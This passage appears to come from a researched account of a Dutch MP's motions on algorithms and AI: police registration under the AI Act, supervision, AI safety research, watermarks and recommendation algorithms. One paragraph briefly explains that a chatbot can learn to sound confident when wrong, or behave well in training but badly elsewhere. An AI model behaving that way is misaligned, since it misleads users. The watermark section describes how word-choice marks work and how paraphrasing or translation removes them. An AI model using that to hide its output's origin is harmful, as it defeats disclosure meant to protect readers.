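Dekker-Abdulaziz said she could understand keeping the algorithm secret if the police were following a particular person. But predictive policing, in which the police use data to forecast crime, affects large groups or whole neighbourhoods, and she said people there would like to know why the police are in their area and not in someone else's. She accepted that safety was important but said human rights weighed even more heavily for D66. Adriaansens thought openness could sometimes be unwise in cases involving groups too, and promised to try to get a letter from the justice ministry before the vote.

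Leijten proposed reversing the rule so that the police would have to register every system unless they could justify an exception. She feared that officials would otherwise keep stretching the exemption. Adriaansens thought they meant the same thing. They agreed that secrecy should be exceptional, but the burden of proof would differ. Under Leijten's version the police would have to justify each omission, while under a general exemption an outsider would have to discover that a system exists before objecting to it.

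The minister's argument works well for a tool built for one case, but it is much weaker for a system that the police use every day. If such a system has no end date, registering it afterwards may mean never registering it. An entry could also explain what a system is for and what kinds of data it uses without revealing next week's patrols. A burglar would learn little from reading that the police forecast burglaries. The police could leave out any details that are still sensitive and publish the rest.

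The House did not vote on the motion that week. The motion was already on hold when it came up on 6 December, and Dekker-Abdulaziz asked to postpone the vote again, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Telecomraad d.d. 6 december 2022* (2022). She may have been waiting for the justice ministry's letter. EU ministers adopted their common position on the Act the same day, so the motion came too late to influence it. The government could still have raised the point in the 2023 negotiations with the European Parliament. It is unclear whether the House ever voted on the motion.

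She had more success in the Netherlands, through a motion by Leijten. The Dutch Algorithm Register also had a blanket exemption for law enforcement, and Leijten asked the government to end it. Under the motion, the police could still keep an algorithm out of the Register if publication would harm an investigation, but they would have to give reasons, and the supervisor could see how the algorithm worked. The House adopted the motion on 4 April 2023, in the same round of votes in which it rejected no. 988. D66 and the ChristenUnie voted for it, and their coalition partners, the VVD and the CDA, voted against. The motion was very close to what Leijten had suggested to Adriaansens in November, though it applied only to the Dutch register.

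### What Article 49 requires

Under Article 49 of the final Act, a public body must register itself and its use of a high-risk system from the Act's main list in an EU database before it uses the system. The public can consult the entries for most subjects. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, go into national registers instead.

Police systems are no longer exempt from registration, but their entries go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national supervisors can access. These entries contain less information than the public ones. The same applies to systems used in migration, asylum and border control.

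Dekker-Abdulaziz therefore got half of what she had asked for. The police have to register, so a supervisor can look up which high-risk systems they use, but a resident cannot. Adriaansens had wanted a compromise in which secrecy ended with the investigation, but Article 49 has no rule that later moves an entry to the public section. The secrecy is a loss for the House, because the motion had defended public registration as a means of parliamentary control, and members of parliament have no access to the secure section.

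Her own example may fall outside the rule. The law enforcement part of the Act's high-risk list mostly covers systems that assess people, for instance their risk of committing a crime or the reliability of evidence against them. A system that only forecasts which streets will have burglaries does not clearly belong on the list. If it doesn't, the police do not have to register it, even in the secure section. Deleting the exemption would not have changed that, because the motion was also limited to high-risk systems.

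### Supervision in 2026

The Act leaves each country to appoint its supervisors and give them powers. The Dutch government sent its plan to the House on 20 April 2026 (Staten-Generaal, *Beslisnota bij Kamerbrief Inrichting toezicht op de naleving van de AI-verordening*, 2026). A chart in the plan, the Tweede Kamer's *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur* (2026), divides the work roughly as follows.

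| Supervisor | Main tasks under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| AP | Banned AI practices, transparency rules, and high-risk AI in areas such as education, recruitment, public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control |
| RDI (digital infrastructure inspectorate) | Central contact point for the Act |
| AFM and DNB (the central bank) | AI in financial services, including credit checks and insurance premiums |
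| Existing product inspectorates | AI in products they already supervise, such as lifts |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court and a senior judge at the Council of State | AI in the administration of justice |

This gives a fuller answer to the question Dekker-Abdulaziz asked in November 2022. The AP would supervise high-risk AI at the police, and also at the tax authority when it decides on benefits such as childcare support. For big tech, the European Commission supervises the large general-purpose models, while recommendation algorithms on social media fall mainly under another European law, the Digital Services Act. Van Huffelen had pointed to that law in February 2023, when Dekker-Abdulaziz worried that nobody would supervise these algorithms.

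It also takes the AP well beyond the three goals of 2022. The AP would get specific rules to enforce, which is much of what Leijten had wanted, but only for AI as the Act defines it. For a simple scoring formula that an official writes by hand, the AP would still have to rely mainly on privacy law.

The AP and the other supervisors need a Dutch law before they can use these powers. The draft, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, makes the minister of economic affairs responsible for the law, whereas the interior ministry had directed the 2022 algorithm supervisor. Security Management's *EU AI Act Nederlandse toezichthouders AP en RDI krijgen sleutelrol* reports that the government opened a public consultation on the draft. The government accepted that the law would come into force later than the Act prescribes, and members of the VVD asked whether the Commission might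 reprimand the Netherlands for the delay.

The supervisors also disagreed about how to divide their tasks. The AFM supported much of the draft but objected to the way it split the financial sector between the AFM and DNB. In the Netherlands, the AFM normally supervises how financial firms treat their customers, and DNB supervises whether they are financially sound. In its *Uitvoeringstoets verordening artificiële intelligentie* (2026), the AFM argued that the draft departed from this division and would hinder effective supervision. The experts had warned the ministry about this kind of problem in 2022, when they advised it to watch out for overlapping powers.

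The European Commission had proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules, the last of which were originally due in August 2027, according to the Raad van de EU. In April 2026 the Dutch government expected the negotiations to change the Act that year and planned to include the changes in its bill where possible, according to its letter to the Tweede Kamer. On 2 August the Commission began enforcing parts of the Act and new transparency rules took effect, as Monterie reported in *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* (2026). It is unclear whether the EU had adopted the postponement by then. A delay would in practice also give the police more time before they have to register anything.

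In November 2026, House members El Boujdaini and Kathmann (2026) proposed in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s.* that the government make an inventory of what supervision of the AI Act requires. They tabled the motion with the economic affairs ministry's 2027 budget, almost five years after the coalition agreement had promised an algorithm supervisor.

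## Generative AI, safety research and expert advice in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text on request, on 30 November 2022, the day Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled her motion on police systems. Within weeks, Dutch pupils were using the chatbot for their homework. Until then she had mostly dealt with systems that score or select people, but in 2023 she also signed eight motions on the wider effects of AI. She was first signatory of four, either alone or with a member of another party, and second signatory of three. She signed the remaining one with a D66 colleague.

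### Schools and the WRR report

On 18 January 2023, Dekker-Abdulaziz and her D66 colleague Paul van Meenen sent written questions to five members of the government (*Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Van Meenen*, 2023). They asked what guidance teachers had for dealing with ChatGPT, how ministers would protect the quality of education, and whether the government's 2019 AI action plan was still adequate given such rapid change. They also asked about jobs, and wanted answers before a committee debate a week later.

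That debate was about *Opgave AI*, a 2021 report by the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the government on long-term questions. The WRR called AI a "system technology", meaning that it would change society as thoroughly as electricity or the combustion engine had. One of the report's ten recommendations was a coordination centre where ministries, supervisors and agencies could share knowledge about AI. The government took a year to respond, and Danai van Weerdenburg of the PVV called its 18-page response, signed by six ministers, window dressing.

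Dekker-Abdulaziz, who was chairing the debate, partly shared the frustration but pointed out that the government had just launched an algorithm supervisor and a register. In her own speech she compared AI to a wave that would roll over the country or carry it forward, depending on how well it prepared. She mentioned Robin, a student who could not take an online exam during the pandemic because her skin colour kept the camera from recognising her. She asked the government for an up-to-date, government-wide AI strategy and for its view on a centre of expertise. When Van Weerdenburg asked whether D66 would support a motion to force the government to set one up, she said she would wait for the government's answer.

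Adriaansens saw no need for a centre. A committee of senior officials already coordinated the ministries, the AP would coordinate the supervisors, and about 500 companies, public bodies and research institutions worked together in the Netherlands AI Coalition. On education, she pointed to 80 million euros for a national laboratory that develops AI for primary and secondary schools, according to the record of the Tweede Kamer.

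Dekker-Abdulaziz also asked whether the EU AI Act would punish a country for protecting human rights better than its neighbours. Adriaansens preferred equal rules throughout Europe and thought stricter Dutch rules would harm the country's position. Dekker-Abdulaziz then asked what would happen if an insurer's AI excluded people. Adriaansens said the national supervisor could intervene and raise the matter with the other countries' supervisors.

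A week later, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Van Meenen followed up their questions about schools with a motion (*Motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Van Meenen*, 2023; 32 034, no. 45). They asked the cabinet to develop an AI strategy for education soon and keep the House informed of its progress. The House apparently adopted the motion, since in March she referred to an adopted motion for an education strategy. It is unclear whether the government ever produced a separate strategy.

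### The motion on AI safety research

On 28 March 2023, after reading out her motion on access to personal data, Dekker-Abdulaziz used her last seventeen seconds of speaking time for motion no. 986 (26 643), probably her most unusual one. In it, she cited the WRR's warning that AI must match society's norms and values, and put the English term "AI alignment" in brackets. She concluded that this required new research, "also called AI safety research", and asked the government to consider how it could encourage such research, for example through NWO, the Dutch research council.

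Van Huffelen left the judgment to the House and did not explain how she would carry out the motion, according to the Tweede Kamer. The House adopted it unanimously on 4 April.

Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD had raised a similar idea in January, also on behalf of the Party for the Animals. She called it "value alignment", described it as a way to ensure that advanced AI always acts on values people consider important, and asked how anyone could build that in.

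Technical researchers usually use "alignment" in a narrower sense, to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. This is hard because developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train the system on something they can measure. A chatbot, for instance, learns partly from people who rate its answers. If those people prefer a confident tone, it may learn to sound confident even when it is wrong. A system can also behave well in training but badly in situations its training did not cover. AI safety research also covers problems beyond alignment, such as deliberate misuse.

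A system can be aligned in one sense but not the other. If tax officials want a model that finds as many errors as possible per check, and get one that does so partly by using nationality, the model is aligned in the narrow sense because it does what they intended, but it violates the norms that Dekker-Abdulaziz had in mind. A society may also agree completely on its values and still have no reliable way to make a system follow them. Research on either problem would have fitted the motion, so it could have led to funding for lawyers and philosophers or for computer scientists.

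It is unclear what the government did with the motion. The motion cannot have led to ROBUST, the most obvious candidate, because Adriaansens had already told the committee about that programme in January, two months earlier. ROBUST is a long-term research programme on trustworthy and explainable AI, with 25 million euros from NWO and 7.5 million from the economic affairs ministry. The motion named no amount or deadline and did not ask for a report back, which made it easy for every party to support but left the House with little to check afterwards.

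### A vision on generative AI

Right after that debate, the House held another on AI. Dekker-Abdulaziz said that the large technology companies seemed to be in a race and that the Netherlands was not prepared. She expected cheating in schools and thought companies might replace more human thinking with chatbots, though she also saw benefits for the economy. She said the 2019 action plan was far out of date and asked for an "integral vision" on the use, potential and risks of new AI products such as generative AI. Adriaansens thought this was a very good idea and left the judgment to the House, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023).

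Rajkowski mentioned a newspaper report from that morning about a suicide in Belgium to which a chatbot had allegedly contributed. Van Weerdenburg objected that such stories often depend on what the user has typed, and warned against treating chatbots as if they could think for themselves. Rajkowski replied that the answer should respect Dutch norms whatever the question was, and that a chatbot should refuse a request for a discriminatory algorithm. In a motion, she asked the cabinet to list the negative effects AI could have on Dutch society, to discuss with organisations how they were reducing the risks before the AI Act applied, and to report by the summer of 2023. Adriaansens left this motion to the House as well.

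Before the vote, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski signed each other's motions without changing the requests. The motion on the vision became no. 1003 (Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski, 2023, *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski*), and the motion on the inventory became no. 1002 (Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz, 2023, *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz*). The House adopted both on 4 April, with only Groep Van Haga voting against. In the same round it rejected Van Weerdenburg's motion for the WRR's coordination centre (Tweede Kamer, 2023, *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie*). D66 voted against that motion, although Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked about a coordination centre in January.

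The government published its vision in January 2024, after she had left the House. Its starting points were that generative AI should be safe and fair, serve people's well-being and autonomy, and contribute to sustainability and prosperity. It came with a study of generative AI by the Rathenau Instituut, which researches the effects of technology on society. In *Overzicht moties en toezeggingen*, an annex to the vision, the government listed both motions among those it had answered, at least in part, with the two documents. The study of the risks therefore arrived about half a year after the deadline in no. 1002. The annex does not mention no. 986, on safety research.

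The government dealt with officials' use of chatbots such as ChatGPT separately from the vision. In December 2023 it told central government organisations that their staff could in principle not use generative AI without a contract with the supplier. It was concerned that suppliers of public chatbots could not show that they complied with privacy and copyright law. In April 2025 it replaced this rule with a more permissive position, under which all public bodies may use generative AI if they assess the risks first and comply with the law. The new position is closer to no. 1003, in which Dekker-Abdulaziz had called some generative AI products potentially very valuable for government work. It is unclear whether the rules changed again in 2026.

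### Watermarks

On 6 July 2023, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski tabled a motion asking the government to put compulsory watermarks on the agenda of the AI Act negotiations (*Motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski*, 30 821, no. 185). The watermarks would apply to AI text and images that drew on copyrighted sources. They argued that generative AI can get facts wrong and cite the wrong sources, which could mislead people about what news media had reported. The House voted the same day, but it is unclear whether it adopted the motion.

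The marking duty in Article 50 of the final Act instead applies when a system generates text, images, sound or video, whatever sources it used. Providers must make sure that software can recognise this output as artificial. Exceptions include tools that only help with standard editing. The duty took effect in August 2026, though the European Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027.

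Article 50 covers more than the motion did and is easier to apply. Developers train large models on vast collections of text and images, much of it under copyright, and usually nobody can tell which works contributed to a particular answer. A duty that depended on copyrighted sources would have covered nearly everything or been impossible to enforce. But a mark under Article 50 does not show whether a chatbot used a journalist's article or whether its statements are true. The Act addresses copyright separately, by requiring providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material.

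Article 50 also requires organisations to disclose when AI generated a text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. This does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper can print a properly edited AI article without a notice.

Marking text is technically harder than marking images, because a text has far fewer parts and a reader can see every one of them. A photograph has millions of pixels, and a program can slightly change the colour of many of them without anyone noticing. It can also repeat the pattern across the picture, so that some of it survives if someone crops or compresses the file.

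One way around this is to hide the mark in the choice of words. A secret rule divides the vocabulary into green and red halves, and the division changes with each preceding word. Where several words would do, the model favours green ones. A person who doesn't know the rule will use about 100 green words in a text of 200, and rarely more than 115. If someone who knows the rule counts 140, a model almost certainly wrote the text. But in a message of 20 words, the same share is only 14 green words, and a human writer would use at least that many in about one message in 17.

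The method also fails where the model has few words to choose from, as in a quotation or a list of names. Rewriting the text can weaken the mark, and translating it with another program can remove it. People can remove marks from images too, but paraphrasing a text takes seconds and keeps its meaning. Article 50 allows for this by requiring marks to be reliable only as far as is technically feasible for each type of content.

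### Recommendation algorithms

Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) tabled a second motion on 6 July, this time with Rajkowski as first signatory. The motion, no. 193, concerned the algorithms that decide which posts people see on social media. They argued that the EU's Digital Services Act gave governments too little power over algorithms that endanger democracy, and asked the cabinet to commit itself to a European ban on "disruptive" recommendation algorithms, for instance through the AI Act.

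Van Huffelen reported on the motion on 7 November, after Henri Bontenbal of the CDA asked for a response. The European Parliament wanted to classify the recommendation algorithms of the very largest platforms as high-risk AI, and the Netherlands had told the Council presidency that it wanted to support this. She added that under the Digital Services Act those platforms must offer users at least one option without profiling-based recommendations, and that all platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations. With that, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties considered the motion dealt with.

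This does not seem to have settled the matter. The motion wanted a ban, but the government had supported regulation, since a high-risk system is legal as long as its provider meets certain requirements. Even that classification did not make it into the final AI Act. Half of the government's answer also relied on the law that the motion had called inadequate. However, Van Huffelen cited research that had found only a limited role for recommendation algorithms in online right-wing extremist radicalisation, which weakens the case for a ban on that ground.

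Buijsse and Rajkowski (2025) renewed the demand two years later. On 2 October 2025, in *Motie van de leden Buijsse en Rajkowski*, they recalled no. 193 and asked the government to press the European Commission about social media. That autumn the House also adopted a motion by Kathmann and Frans Timmermans for a full European ban on radicalising algorithms. Eddie van Marum, by then the state secretary for digitalisation, considered it superfluous because the largest platforms already had to assess and reduce the risk of radicalisation. By June 2026 the coalition agreement included a ban on "addictive, polarising and anti-democratic" algorithms. The Rathenau Instituut responded with a position paper, *Niet verbieden, maar aanpassen* ("don't ban, adapt") (2026). A ban would certainly need a more precise target than "disruptive", since every platform has to put posts in some order and even newest-first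 is an algorithm.

### An advisory body for AI

In October 2023, a month before the election, Dekker-Abdulaziz again raised the question of where the government should get its expertise. In September, Van Huffelen had written in the newspaper NRC that she wanted a "rapid response team" of experts from inside and outside government to follow new technology.

In a debate on 18 October, Rajkowski introduced a motion with Dekker-Abdulaziz (21 501-33, no. 1041) asking the government to investigate whether a Dutch advisory body on AI would be useful when events moved too fast for legislation, and whether an existing body could take on the work. Van Huffelen supported the motion. She envisaged a team that could intervene as well as advise (Tweede Kamer, *Telecomraad (informeel) 23-24 oktober 2023*, 2023). The House adopted the motion that day with no group voting against it (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen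 moties Telecomraad (informeel) 23-24 oktober 2023*, 2023).

In the next debate that morning, Dekker-Abdulaziz said she had planned a motion on the same subject and was no longer sure what to do with it. She tabled it "just in case" and left it to the officials to sort out the overlap. In *Motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski* (26 643, no. 1075), Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski (2023) went further than no. 1041. They asked the government to set up an independent team by the first quarter of 2024, using existing working groups where possible. They cited, among other reasons, the WRR's advice to create a coordination centre, which D66 had voted against in April.

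Van Huffelen agreed to leave the motion to the House if she could interpret it more loosely. She would explain the team's possible design by the first quarter of 2024, rather than set up the team by then. She wanted time to work out its tasks and did not want to be tied to existing structures. Dekker-Abdulaziz accepted this, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Digitaliserende overheid* (2023). The House adopted the motion on 24 October, again with no group voting against, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Digitaliserende overheid* (2023).

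The annex to the January 2024 vision lists no. 1075 but prints the text of the overlapping no. 1041 beneath it. A reader would think the House had asked only for an investigation, because the annex does not mention an independent team or a date. It is unclear whether the government ever set up the team.

In September 2025 the House was still asking for something similar. Kathmann and Six Dijkstra (2025), in *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra*, wrote that the government had a blind spot for AI and called for a council of independent experts. Van Marum advised against the motion, but the House adopted it on 2 October. In his letter of 9 December, *Plan van aanpak aangenomen ontraden moties* (2025), Van Marum explained that the WRR, the Court of Audit and several other bodies already advised on AI, and that he did not want another one to overlap with them. He would instead use the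 new NDS-Raad, which advises on the Dutch digitalisation strategy as a whole. Its members include experts from business and science, but also people from the government it advises.
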